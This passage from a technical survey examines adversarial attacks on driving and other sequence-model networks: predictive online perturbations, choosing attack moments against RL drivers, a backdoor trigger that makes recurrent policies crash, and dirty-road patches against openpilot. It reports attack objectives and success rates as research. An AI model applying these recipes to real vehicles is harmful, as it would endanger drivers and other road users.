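Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, extended the problem to networks that produce an output at every step. The attacker has a target output for each step, and the loss $L^{\text{adv}}_i$ measures how far the network's output at step $i$ is from that target. At step $t$ the past losses are fixed, so the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the remaining ones small:

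$$\delta_t = \arg\min_{\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \Big( \underbrace{L^{\text{adv}}_t}_{\text{present}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=t+1}^{T} L^{\text{adv}}_i}_{\text{future}} \Big)$$

The attacker can calculate the first term but not the second, which depends on frames that have not arrived. The two extreme reference attacks are the greedy attack, which minimises only the first term, and the clairvoyant attack, which receives the true future frames and minimises both. The clairvoyant attack is impossible on a real stream.

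By hitting the current target exactly, the greedy attacker can end up further from later ones. Suppose the memory holds a single number, the sum of its inputs so far. The clean inputs are all zero, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The attacker wants the memory to be 0.1 at step 1 and −0.2 at steps 2 and 3. The greedy attacker adds 0.1 and hits the first target, but can then only bring the memory down to 0 and −0.1, so the squared errors add up to 0.05. An attacker who looks ahead misses the first target by leaving the memory at 0, which lets it reach −0.1 and −0.2 at the next two steps and lowers the total to 0.02.

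Joe and colleagues' main proposal, the predictive attack, uses forecasts in place of the frames that haven't arrived yet. A second network predicts the next $K$ inputs from those seen so far. The attacker runs the target network on these predictions and uses PGD to adjust the current perturbation together with those planned for later steps. Only the current perturbation goes into the stream. When the next real frame arrives, the attacker discards the old plan and makes a new one. (Deka and colleagues also compute a new perturbation at each step, as a feedback controller does.) Looking further ahead strengthens the attack until the forecasts become unreliable, and then weakens it.

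A cheaper variant does without forecasting. It fills in the future with inputs drawn at random from past data, ignoring their order.

### Why random futures work almost as well

Joe and colleagues tested the attacks on six tasks. In four of them, the network assigns a label at every step, and success is the share of steps at which it assigns the attacker's chosen label. Two of these four tasks involve classifying pictures of digits or clothing, shown one column at a time. The other two are predicting whether a hospital patient will die and identifying people from the movements of a sensor.

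At the largest budget for each task, the predictive attack achieved on average 98% of the clairvoyant attack's success and 138% of the greedy attack's. Random sampling achieved 93% of the predictive attack's performance. The greedy attack achieved about 72% by the same measure, so sampling random futures closes roughly three quarters of the gap between the greedy and predictive attacks. This estimate is rough because averages of ratios do not combine exactly.

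Randomly sampled future inputs are wrong, but the attacker still runs the perturbation through the target's real recurrent weights, starting from its real hidden state. The attacker learns which changes will persist in memory and which way they will push later outputs. In the one-number memory above, a change made now has the same effect on every later value whatever inputs follow, so forecasting those inputs would not help predict how the change propagates. In an LSTM, later inputs do affect this because they set the gates, but on these tasks the exact inputs seem to have mattered much less than how the network carries its state forward.

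There is another possible explanation. Random inputs from the same dataset may resemble the true future well enough to serve as crude forecasts. A further test counts against this as the whole story. Joe and colleagues replaced 40% of each forecast with random noise, at smaller budgets than in the main comparison for some tasks:

| Task | Predictive | Predictive with noisy forecasts | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
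| Digits | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Clothing | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Patient mortality | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Identifying people | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Steering (error, so lower is better for the attacker) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

On four of the five tasks, the attack with noisy forecasts kept most of the advantage over the greedy attack. On the fifth, identifying people, it did worse than greedy, so forecast quality evidently matters for some networks. Joe and colleagues nevertheless describe the predictive attack as better on every task.

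The predictive attack's advantage over the greedy attack was largest for the network that predicts patient mortality. Joe and colleagues suspect that this network relies more on its memory than the others do, since a patient's condition may depend on records from several hours earlier. If so, the size of the advantage indicates how much a network depends on past inputs.

### The steering experiment

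The fifth task is the closest to driving. Joe and colleagues trained a CNN followed by an LSTM, the same general kind of network as the running example, to predict steering angles from video released by Udacity, an online education company. Each sequence lasted 0.67 seconds and had 20 frames, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. They forecast frames with CrevNet, a video prediction network. The attacker's target angle changed during the clip. The sixth task is to predict a building's electricity use.

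When each pixel could change by at most 0.05, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels, the mean squared distance from the target was 0.35 for the predictive attack and 0.41 for the greedy one. Planning ahead reduced the error by about 15%. The figures of 98% and 138% apply to the labelling tasks, not to steering.

The predictive attack moved the steering towards the attacker's target, but the average squared error against that target was still much larger than the network's normal error. Without an attack, the network's squared error against the human driver's angles was 0.05.

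Consecutive frames at 30 per second are nearly identical, so forecasting the rest of a clip this short is fairly easy. A car approaching a junction, where other drivers may do several things, would be a harder test. The clips are also too short to show whether a false memory lasts for seconds. The network of Eraqi and colleagues, by comparison, reads a five-second window.

This was an open-loop test. In a closed loop, a successful attack would change the car's view and make forecasts learned from normal driving unreliable. The attacker would need to predict both the traffic and the car's response to the attack. The success of random sampling suggests that bad forecasts might not prevent the attack from working, but Joe and colleagues did not test this.

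### Choosing when the error appears

An attacker may want the output to be wrong only during a particular interval, either because errors do the most damage then or because someone is watching at other times. Joe and colleagues call this a time-window attack. It minimises a weighted sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \gamma_i L^{\text{adv}}_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{inside the window, with the attacker's target} \\ \tau & \text{outside it, with the correct output as the target} \end{cases}$$

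The weight $\tau$ sets how much an error before the window counts. At $\tau = 0.05$, such an error counts one twentieth as much as an equal error inside the window.

In the steering test, the window covered the last quarter of the clip. When the attacker gave no weight to the earlier frames, the steering was already wrong before the window began. With the time-window objective, the error stayed lower at first and rose once the window began. Joe and colleagues found that a larger $\tau$ keeps the early outputs closer to normal but weakens the attack inside the window.

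This kind of preparation depends on the network's memory. In an LSTM, the attacker can store a change in the cell state while the output gate, or the layers after it, keep the steering close to normal. The window corresponds to the dangerous moment in the earlier measure of harm, because only outputs inside it count towards the attacker's objective.

A second objective makes the error sudden. Joe and colleagues define the surprise error as the largest error in the sequence minus the average error:

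$$\max_i |y_i - \hat{y}_i| - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

where $y_i$ is the correct angle and $\hat{y}_i$ the output under attack. A steady error of 0.3 over 20 frames scores zero. An error of 0.05 in 19 frames and 0.6 in the other scores about 0.52, even though its average is only about a quarter as large.

On the steering task, at a budget of 0.08, the predictive attack with this objective produced about 2.09 times the surprise error of the ordinary predictive and greedy attacks. Some advantage is to be expected, since neither of those attacks was designed to cause abrupt changes. Joe and colleagues argue that a sudden change in steering angle does more damage than a smooth one because the victim has less chance to react.

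Without a closed-loop test, it is hard to say whether that is true of a car. A one-frame spike lasts about 0.03 seconds, and the machinery between the network and the wheels may smooth it out. The small robot cars tested in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) have motor controllers that limit how fast a command can change. A smaller error that persists could move a vehicle further off course than a larger one that lasts one frame.

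### What the attacker must know, and how fast

The predictive attack needs white-box access to the target network and examples of its input streams. Joe and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew only the network's architecture and computed perturbations on a separately trained copy. On the labelling tasks, the attack kept an average of 63% of its white-box performance. For steering, at a budget of 0.06, the squared distance from the target rose from 0.30 with white-box access to 0.47 without it, which is worse than the greedy attack's result with white-box access and a smaller budget.

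The attack on steering was also too slow to run on live video, even though it used no future frames. It needed about 0.25 seconds per frame to reach 90% of its full effect, while a new frame arrives about every 0.03 seconds. Seven or eight frames would pass during each calculation, and a 0.67-second clip would take about five seconds to attack. The hospital and electricity tasks didn't have this problem, because their inputs arrive every hour and every ten minutes, respectively, and the calculations took only 0.03 and 0.05 seconds.

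Joe and colleagues expected faster hardware or a smaller forecasting network to close the gap. Processors have improved since 2022, but an attacker who has to use the vehicle's own computer still has limited computing power. Nguyen and colleagues ran PGD live on a small robot car whose network steers from single images. Ten rounds of PGD on every third frame raised processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. The attack disturbed the steering, but it slowed the system so much that a simple timing monitor could have detected it. FGSM, which takes one step, added little delay.

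Using a perturbation late works poorly when the input changes quickly. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) tested this in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* while developing a way to protect conversations from automatic eavesdropping. Their main target was DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser with recurrent layers, which normally got 11.3% of words wrong. PGD with access to the full recording raised the error rate to 100.9%, which is possible because inserted words also count as errors. When they computed the PGD perturbation on one stretch of speech and played it over the next, the error rate was only 20.5%.

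They forecast the perturbation instead of the speech. They trained a convolutional network to take the last two seconds of sound and produce half a second of noise that would work against whatever the speaker was likely to say next. The recogniser's error rate reached 80.2%, and each calculation took 0.014 seconds, compared with more than three seconds for PGD. Almost all the slow optimisation happens during training. Against a different recogniser, not used in training, the error rate rose only from 3.8% to 28.0%.

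Road video changes more slowly than speech, so an attacker may also be able to reuse results from earlier frames. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), Zhou, Chen and colleagues started each calculation from the previous frame's result, which let the attack keep up with a camera cycle of 50 milliseconds. They also confined the change to a small part of the image. They assumed that the attacker could already read and alter the camera images inside the car.

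An attacker can also calculate a single perturbation in advance and apply it to every frame. *VidDoS* (2026) describes such an attack on language models that interpret driving video. The attack delays the model's next decision by making it produce very long answers, but does not steer it towards a particular action. Faint noise across the image had almost no effect, while a patch that replaced part of the picture worked well. A fixed pattern requires no computation at run time, but it cannot adapt to what the network currently has in memory.

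These faster methods weaken the objection that online attacks take too long. But none has been combined with Joe and colleagues' planning through a steering network's hidden state, so the evidence for speed and the evidence for exploiting memory come from different systems.

### Choosing frames without knowing what comes next

The attacks on Joe and colleagues' tasks are all allowed to alter every frame. An attacker limited to a few frames has to choose which ones to alter before seeing the rest of the stream, which is harder because most of the measures of criticality discussed earlier require the whole sequence. When a promising frame arrives, the attacker doesn't know whether a better one will follow.

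*Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) compares attacking a live stream to the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one by one and must accept or reject each on the spot. With one position to fill, the standard rule is to reject roughly the first 37% of candidates and then take the first who is better than all of them. The attacker in the paper can attack $k$ items. It watches the first part of the stream without attacking and remembers the $k$ highest scores. It then attacks any later item whose score exceeds the lowest on the list, updating the list each time, until it has used all $k$ attacks.

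In a long stream whose items arrive in random order, this rule obtains on average at least 42.7% of the best possible total when the attacker may choose two items, and at least 47.7% when the attacker may choose four. These are worst-case guarantees. Mladenovic and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that treat each image separately.

Neither condition holds for a recurrent network in traffic. The danger at a junction builds up over several seconds, so a rule that attacks the first frame that would do more damage than the earlier ones may use up its attacks at the start of the approach, before the most damaging moment. Altering one frame also changes the network's memory, which changes the value of attacking the next frame, whereas hiring one candidate in the secretary problem does not make the others better or worse.

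A more recent method, *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026), adjusts its threshold for attacking as the stream goes on. It was tested on forecasts of household electricity use. At each step, the forecaster gives a range within which the next value should lie. The attacker records recent ranges and attacks only when the current one is among the widest. Attacking fewer than 10% of steps produced errors up to 2.42 times as large as those from an existing attack that does not select which steps to target.

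Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues present these as moments when the forecaster is most confident. But a wide range normally means it is less confident, as their own account of volatile and stable periods implies. They also measure the error only at the attacked steps. Demand is hard to forecast at volatile moments even without an attack, so some of the larger error may come from the choice of steps rather than the attack. Their forecaster is a CNN that reads a sliding window, so it is unclear how well the rule would find critical steps for an LSTM.

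### Defending an endless stream

Joe and colleagues considered existing defences unsuitable for online tasks and left better ones to future work. *RNN-Guard* (2023) has since offered certified protection for RNNs against attacks on several frames. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, address streams of unlimited length. They add random noise to each input and prove that an attack can change the model's average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most

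$$w \, \psi(\epsilon), \qquad \psi(\epsilon) = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

$w$ is the number of inputs in the window, $\epsilon$ is the average size of the perturbation, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. The function erf, which comes from the normal distribution, rises from 0 towards 1. If the perturbation averages a tenth of $\sigma$, the limit is 0.40 for a window of ten frames and about 1 for a window of 25, which guarantees nothing.

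The length of the stream does not appear in the formula, because an altered frame eventually leaves the window. Kumar and colleagues note that for models that use the entire past, earlier guarantees weaken as the stream gets longer, until they are worthless.

Their guarantee and the limit on the attacker also both apply to the average over the stream, so the attacker can save the budget for a critical moment, such as a car's approach to a stop sign. Over 1,000 frames, a guarantee that average performance falls by no more than 0.01 would still allow ten consecutive frames of complete failure.

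## Choosing the moment to disturb an agent that drives

An attacker who saves the whole attack budget for one moment has to recognise that moment before it passes. Most research on this problem uses agents that learn to drive through reinforcement learning, in which a policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) improves by trial and error to earn more reward. The agents drive in closed-loop simulators, where each action affects what happens next, so a wrong action can end in a crash.

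### How one wrong action carries forward

A wrong action moves the car, and every later observation then comes from the new position. The position carries the error forward much as a hidden state does. Let $s_k$ be the situation on the road at step $k$, $\pi$ the policy, $a$ its action and $F$ the physics of the car and the traffic. Then

$$s_{k+1} = F(s_k, \pi(s_k)), \qquad \frac{ds_{k+1}}{ds_k} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}$$

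The first term of the derivative describes how a small displacement changes if the controls stay the same, and the second describes the policy's correction. Multiplying the derivatives over many steps gives a product like the one for an RNN, even when the policy has no memory.

A competent policy shrinks most displacements over time. Suppose a wrong action pushes the car 0.5 metres sideways and the policy removes 10% of the remaining offset at each step, leaving about 6 centimetres after 20 steps. The error is harmless if the car has a metre of free road on that side, but if a barrier is 0.4 metres away, the car hits it before the policy can start correcting. The best moment to attack therefore depends on how much room the car has, which an attacker can't determine from the network's gradients alone.

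### Predicting the damage of a single step

The preference gap of Lin and colleagues is based only on the agent's current choice of action. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed looking a few steps ahead. Their critical point attack uses a prediction model, a network that takes the current state and an action and outputs the next state. At each step of the drive, the attacker first uses this model to predict the state $M$ steps later if the agent is left alone. The attacker then repeats the prediction for every wrong action, or sequence of wrong actions, that an attack lasting $N$ steps could force. These predictions assume that the agent returns to its own policy after the $N$ steps.

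A function $T$ measures how dangerous a state is, and the damage score is the difference that the interference makes:

$$D_t = \left| T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M}) \right|$$

Here $s'$ is the predicted state with interference and $s$ is the predicted state without it. If the score exceeds a threshold $\Delta$, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the agent takes the damaging action. Otherwise the attacker waits and repeats the calculation at the next step.

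Sun and colleagues tested this in TORCS, a car racing simulator, with $T$ as the car's distance from the centre of the track. They set $N$ to 1 and $M$ to 3, because a wrong steering angle takes a couple of steps to show its effect, and compared 200 possible angles at every step. Suppose that in three steps the car would be 0.1 from the centre without interference, 0.3 after a forced left turn, and 0.75 after a forced right turn. The scores for the two turns are 0.2 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker forces the right turn.

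The score counts any change in position as damage, so moving a car from 0.7 to 0.1 scores 0.6 even though the car ends up safer. The attacker also has to define $T$ by hand for each task. Sun and colleagues tried using the agent's reward as a general substitute, but their predictions of the reward became inaccurate over longer horizons.

A single attacked step was enough to make the car crash or lose control in most cases, and a threshold of about 0.82 worked best. With a lower threshold, the attacker acts at moments when an attack does little harm, and a higher one makes suitable moments hard to find. Sun and colleagues checked the predictions by forcing the candidate angles in the simulator and recording whether the car crashed. The score identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the cases were safe. If four fifths were,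 a predictor that always predicted "safe" would be 80% accurate.

### Corners and straights

The preference gap requires a probability for each action, so to compare this method with the critical point attack, Sun and colleagues trained a second agent that chooses among a few fixed steering angles. The preference-gap method had to attack about 80 steps in a 400-step episode to do as much damage as the critical point attack did with one.

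The two methods also led to attacks at different places on the track. The damage score was highest near a corner, where the car is unstable and a wrong turn easily takes it off the track. The preference gap was largest on a straight. The agent's reward increases with speed along the track, so it earns more on straights and strongly prefers the action that keeps it going. But the strength of that preference is a poor measure of how close the car is to crashing, and on a straight the car usually has room to recover.

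However, the ratio of 80 to 1 overstates the value of timing. The critical point attack chooses both the moment and the most damaging steering angle, while the preference-gap method forces the agent's lowest-ranked action. The advantage was also much smaller in the Atari games Pong and Breakout, where the critical point attack needed two steps and the preference-gap method needed six and five, respectively.

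The experiment also does not compare time steps at a fixed perturbation size, although the definition of a critical time step requires it. Sun and colleagues generated the perturbations by searching for a small change that forces a chosen action, and some time steps may need a larger change than others.

### Learning when to attack

Sun and colleagues' second method, the antagonist attack, trains a second policy, the antagonist, which receives the same state as the victim and outputs a number $p$ and a wrong action. When $p$ exceeds 0.5 and the budget allows, the attacker perturbs the observation to induce that action. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's reward, so it learns by trial and error when an attack would reduce the victim's reward most. The method needs neither a prediction model nor a hand-made damage function.

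The antagonist had to disturb the agent at three steps in the Atari games, one more than the critical point attack, and at one to five steps in four simulated robot tasks. Sun and colleagues did not test the antagonist on driving.

*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) adapts the idea to driving. A simulated car turns left across traffic at a junction without traffic lights. The policy controls only acceleration and braking. Its inputs are the car's speed and direction and the relative positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. The attacker sees these inputs as well as the action the policy is about to take and the number of attacks left.

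They changed the antagonist's reward to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. An antagonist trained only to lower the victim's reward may learn to slow the car down rather than make it crash.

The next table gives collision rates over 100 test drives of at most 30 steps, with the average number of attacks per drive in brackets. FGSM generates the perturbations. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard learning algorithms, and FNI-RL is a method for training safer drivers.

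| Driving policy | No attack | Attack on every step | Learned timing | Action replaced directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) | 100% (1.6) |
| SAC | 0% | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) | 100% (3.9) |
| TD3 | 20% | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) | 94% (1.9) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) | 94% (2.8) |

Two or three well-chosen attacks caused nearly as many collisions as an attack on every step. Against FNI-RL, the average number of attacks stayed at around three even when the limit rose from five to ten. With PGD included, the learned attack caused collisions in 64% to 84% of drives in light traffic and 88% to 98% in heavy traffic. One would expect this difference if the attacker looks for moments when another car is close.

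The agents were not strong drivers. Each had trained for only 12,000 steps, and the PPO policy crashed in 32% of drives in light traffic without any attack. Fan and colleagues also call their attack black-box, but FGSM and PGD need the gradients of the policy or of a substitute for it. They did not try the same attacks at randomly chosen moments. Their random baseline attacked at almost every step with randomly chosen actions, so it tests the choice of action rather than the timing.

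A follow-up by Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, added a second scenario, in which the car joins a main road from a slip road. They trained a network to imitate successful attacks and used it to guide a new attacker. Against a PPO policy, the imitator on its own had these collision rates:

| Most attacks allowed | Perturbation limit | Left turn | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 51% | 16% |
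| 7 | 0.05 | 67% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 69% | 8% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 83% | 46% |

More attacks helped in both the left turn and merging, but larger perturbations helped only in the left turn. This may be because a single wrong action can put a turning car in front of crossing traffic, while a bad merge may take several. The imitator may also have learned merging less well. At the smallest budget, the new attacker, guided by the imitator, improved on an unguided one by more than 10%. Defenders have started to train against similar attackers, as in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), where a limited budget forces the attacker to concentrate on safety-critical moments.

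### Old readings at the wrong time

*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about timing because it compares learned timing with random timing. The attacker replaces either the camera image or the car's speed and planned route with the reading from ten steps earlier. It adds no noise, so each reading is genuine, but the policy combines inputs from two different times. A learned attacker decides when to do this and which input to delay, with at most 30 attacks in a drive of up to 50 steps.

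They used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic camera images, in a town with dense traffic. These are the collision rates for three driving policies, over five sets of 50 drives:

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| One input delayed, at random times | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Both inputs delayed, at random times | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| PGD noise, at learned times | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
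| One input delayed, at learned times | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

Delaying one input at random times had almost no effect, though it used nearly all 30 attacks. An attack that learned when to delay and which input to delay caused four to nine times as many collisions with fewer attacks. Part of the gain may come from choosing the better input, but delaying both inputs at random times was also much less effective. Against a fourth policy, which uses a vision-language model, the learned attack caused collisions in 62% of drives, compared with at most 2% for every other attack.

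However, the attacker intervened 24 to 27 times per drive on average, or about half of the maximum number of steps. Good timing helped a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show that attacking at only a few steps would have been enough.

DARRL is a method for making policies withstand worst-case perturbations of their observations, but Xiong and Chang trained their own version on clean observations. It was the only one of the three policies that noise harmed more than delays did. So how much an attacker gains by acting at a given moment depends on the kind of disturbance and the policy, as well as the traffic.

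### Waiting until the attack is likely to work

An attacker can also choose moments by how well the perturbation is likely to work. *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2022) describes an attack on vehicles that keep a target's detected outline in the centre of the camera image in order to follow it. The attack runs as malicious software inside the vehicle and makes the detector output a false outline. One network sets the position of the false outline, and another generates the perturbation in a single pass, which is fast enough for live video.

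A third component decides whether to use the result. It estimates the generator's error for the chosen outline and compares it with the average error over other possible outlines. The attack goes ahead only if the chosen outline's estimated error is lower, which suggests that it is easier than average to fake. This criterion does not directly measure danger, although the network that places the outline learns from what happens to the vehicle.

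In four simulated settings, this switch attacked between 43% and 73% of the frames. It caused collisions in fewer episodes than attacking every frame did for a drone approaching a car (52% against 76%) and for a vehicle among cars and trucks (20% against 36%). The rates were about the same when the vehicle followed a single car (74% and 76%). In the fourth setting, traffic, collisions were rare under both attacks, but the attacker was rewarded there for making the vehicle fall behind rather than for crashing it. Yoon and colleagues also made a small indoor drone crash after ten minutes of live training.

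Waiting made the attack less frequent, but also less harmful in two settings. The detector may be easy to fool at a moment when fooling it would not cause a crash.

### Which of these drivers had a memory?

The TORCS agent steers from current sensor readings, such as its speed and its distance from the centre of the track, and Sun and colleagues describe no recurrent layer. One step after the attack, its input is accurate again and it has no false memory to act on. The car crashes because the wrong action has left it in a bad position. The experiment is good evidence that some moments on the road are dangerous, but not that an attack can corrupt a driving agent's memory.

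The same applies to most of the later studies. The policies in *Less is More* and its follow-up act on the current state of nearby traffic, and those of Xiong and Chang act on the current image, speed and route, with no recurrence described. Yoon and colleagues use a GRU, but only in the attacker. In two of their settings the victim smooths or tracks the detected outlines over time, a simple form of memory, but they did not measure how much of the damage came through that memory.

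*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) classifies about 50 attacks by the attacker's knowledge and goal, whether the attack depends on earlier states, and other criteria. It does not classify them by whether the victim has a memory, which makes this difference easy to overlook.

Attacking a recurrent policy would also require a different damage score. Sun and colleagues score actions, so two perturbations that cause the same wrong turn count as equally harmful. This is correct for a policy without memory, but in an LSTM, one perturbation might leave the cell state almost intact while the other erases information that the car needs ten seconds later. The attacker would have to predict the hidden state and the cell state along with the car's position, and a three-step horizon could miss most of the damage.

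In the last column of the table from *Less is More*, the attacker replaces the policy's action directly and leaves its observations clean. This suggests a way to measure how much of an attack's effect comes through the memory. With a recurrent policy, an experimenter could cause the same wrong action at the same moment in two runs, by replacing the action in one and perturbing the input in the other. The car would make the same initial mistake in both, but only the perturbed input would put false information into the memory, so any later difference between the runs would come from that information.

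### A recurrent driver with a hidden trigger

Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, attacked recurrent driving policies through their training. They assume that a developer hires an outside company to train the policy, and that the company secretly rewards it for crashing after a certain trigger. This is called a trojan or backdoor attack. Demontis and colleagues class it as a training-time attack, unlike those of Sun, Yoon, Fan and their colleagues.

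The trigger is a short sequence of lane and speed changes by another car at a particular distance from the victim. An accomplice can perform it in ordinary traffic without touching the victim's sensors. Yu and Liu planted triggers in three kinds of policy: one with a GRU and attention (which weighs the surrounding vehicles by relevance), one with recurrence alone, and one with attention but no memory. The table gives the share of triggers that led to a crash within a set time.

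| Scenario | GRU and attention | Recurrence only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first trigger | 100% | 39% | 4% |
| Highway, second trigger | 100% | 33% | 5% |
| Overtaking on a two-way road | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 98.5% | 79% | 31% |

The policy with both components crashed on average 1.8 to 4.4 seconds after the trigger. In normal traffic its average reward differed from that of a clean policy by at most 3.1%, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the trigger.

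Memory clearly helps a policy recognise a sequence of movements, and the policy without it mostly failed to react. The roundabout results are less clear, because even clean policies crashed there in 20% to 82% of drives, so some crashes after the trigger may not have been caused by it. The policy with recurrence alone was still improving when its highway training ended, which may explain part of its lower success rate.

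But the trojan is in the weights. They make the agent crash in response to what the other car did, which the hidden state can record accurately. An evasion attack on the hidden state would make that record false and leave the weights unchanged.

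## Memory in real driving software and what attacks on it have shown

Most of the attacks on simulated drivers targeted research agents with no recurrent memory. The software in cars on the road is harder to study because most companies keep it private. The main exception is openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai that steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. Its memory has changed a good deal since researchers first attacked it.

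### From a recurrent state to a fixed window

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the lane-detection networks in three early versions of openpilot. Version 0.5.9 used a CNN followed by a plain RNN. Versions 0.6.6 and 0.7.0 (December 2019) used a GRU instead. The network received a camera image twenty times a second, along with 512 numbers that one of its middle layers had produced for the previous frame. Lane lines hardly change between frames, so these numbers helped keep the detected lines steady.

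Comma.ai later removed the GRU. In its release notes for *openpilot 0.9.0*, the company explains that GRUs tend to learn a compressed summary of the past, which made the model slow to react to sudden changes. The replacement takes in a fixed length of history and encodes the features of each frame separately. Comma.ai found that the new model reacted faster and was less prone to "cheating", its word for exploiting flaws in the training simulator.

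Later versions kept the window. The driving policy in *openpilot 0.11* is a small transformer that reads the last two seconds of driving at five frames per second. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent production model, whose transformer reads eight pairs of frames with 0.2 seconds between pairs, so the oldest pair is about 1.4 seconds older than the newest.

A bad frame leaves a window like this after a known time, whatever the frame contained, as it does in the five-second window of Eraqi and colleagues. A GRU has no such cut-off. If its update gate stayed at 0.01, the direct path would still hold 67% of a disturbance after two seconds at 20 frames per second, and 13% after ten seconds.

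While the bad frame is inside the window, though, it may do as much harm as in a recurrent network, or more, because it is part of the input to every decision and a transformer need not pay less attention to it as it ages. But it cannot erase the earlier frames the way a closed forget gate can. They are still in the window as separate entries, so the bad frame can at most draw attention away from them.

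Developers could also change the length of the window. *openpilot 0.10.3* introduced an attention layer that accepts histories of varying length, although this did not change the model's behaviour at the time. A system with a short camera window may also keep other records for longer. Gao and colleagues adapted openpilot to follow routes through cities and added a memory that collects navigation messages and holds route points up to 72 metres ahead. An altered camera frame would not directly change the contents of that memory.

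Other companies may not have made the same change. Sato and colleagues wanted to test other lane-centering systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, but openpilot was the only one in production with open code. They describe recurrent networks as common in lane detection. Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, is also open source. In the version researchers attacked in 2020, the object tracker carried information forward with a hand-designed filter instead of a learned state.

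### Lane centering and the patch on the road

Sato and colleagues attacked openpilot 0.7.0, which had the GRU, using a patch on the road surface that looked like ordinary dirt. In each of 40 ten-second clips of real driving, they tried to push the car once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 80 scenarios. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios, depending on how visible they allowed the patch to be, and took about 0.9 seconds on average.

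Although the clips were recordings, the test was close to closed-loop because Sato and colleagues calculated where the car would be after each steering decision and shifted the next image to match. This mattered a great deal to the attack, as a simpler version that optimised the patch for a single frame seen from random positions did 50 to 74 percentage points worse at every patch length tested. The patch also stayed in view throughout in that version, even though it was a "single-frame" attack.

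They argue that fooling the network for one frame could hardly move the car. Openpilot limited how fast the steering could turn, so one wrong output could change the steering angle by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived. At 72 km/h, that would move the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres. The car would also point slightly off course, but even uncorrected, it would drift only about a centimetre over the next second.

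The effect grows quickly when the wrong outputs continue. If the steering keeps turning at its limit, the sideways movement $y$ after $n$ frames at this speed is roughly

$$y \approx 0.1\,n^3 \text{ millimetres}$$

because the steering angle builds up while the car is already turning. Ten wrong frames in a row move the car about 10 centimetres, and 15 move it about 34. On a local road, 28.5 centimetres was enough to leave the lane, which would take about 0.7 seconds. The attack's average of 0.9 seconds, which also includes highway driving, suggests that it kept the network wrong nearly all the time.

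The argument about single frames covers only one wrong output, but a recurrent network may produce many wrong outputs from one wrong input. If an error had persisted in the GRU for 15 frames after a single altered image, the steering limit would not have kept the car in its lane. Sato and colleagues did not test this. They say only that the recurrent state would not by itself stop a single-frame attack, since without the steering limit one sufficiently wrong output could turn the wheel a long way at once.

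Their comparison of openpilot versions is the only part of the study that varies the kind of memory:

| Version | Network | Attack success | Average time to leave the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5.9 | CNN and plain RNN | 100% | 0.919 seconds |
| 0.6.6 | CNN, batch normalisation and GRU | 90% | 0.940 seconds |
| 0.7.0 | CNN and GRU | 100% | 0.887 seconds |

The GRU should remember for longer than the plain RNN, but it did not clearly make the car safer or more vulnerable. The networks also differed in size, with version 0.5.9 having less than half as many weights as the others. Sato and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, explains the lower success rate against version 0.6.6. The patch was also in view the whole time, so a longer memory had little opportunity to matter.

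In a simulator, the attack made the car crash from all 18 starting positions, into either a concrete barrier on a highway or an oncoming truck on a local road. Sato and colleagues then drove a real Toyota Camry past cardboard boxes at about 45 km/h. It hit them in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal runs, and its automatic emergency braking never engaged. But in the Camry test they replaced the lane-detection network's outputs with a recorded sequence of wrong ones, so the test shows how the rest of the car responds to bad lane lines, not how the network's memory works.

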